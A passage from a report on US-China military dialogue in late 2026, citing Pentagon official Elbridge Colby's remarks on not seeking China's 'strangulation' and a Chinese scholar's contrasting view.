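The two armed forces also kept talking. In November they held a two-day meeting in Washington on crisis communications and another in Shanghai on preventing unsafe encounters. On December 1 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or regime change, though it insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region. He added that he thought the Chinese understood this (Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon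 official says*, 2026). Colby may be right about the officials he meets, but Xiao had written in March that American talk of security was widely seen in China as cover for a plan to contain the country's development.
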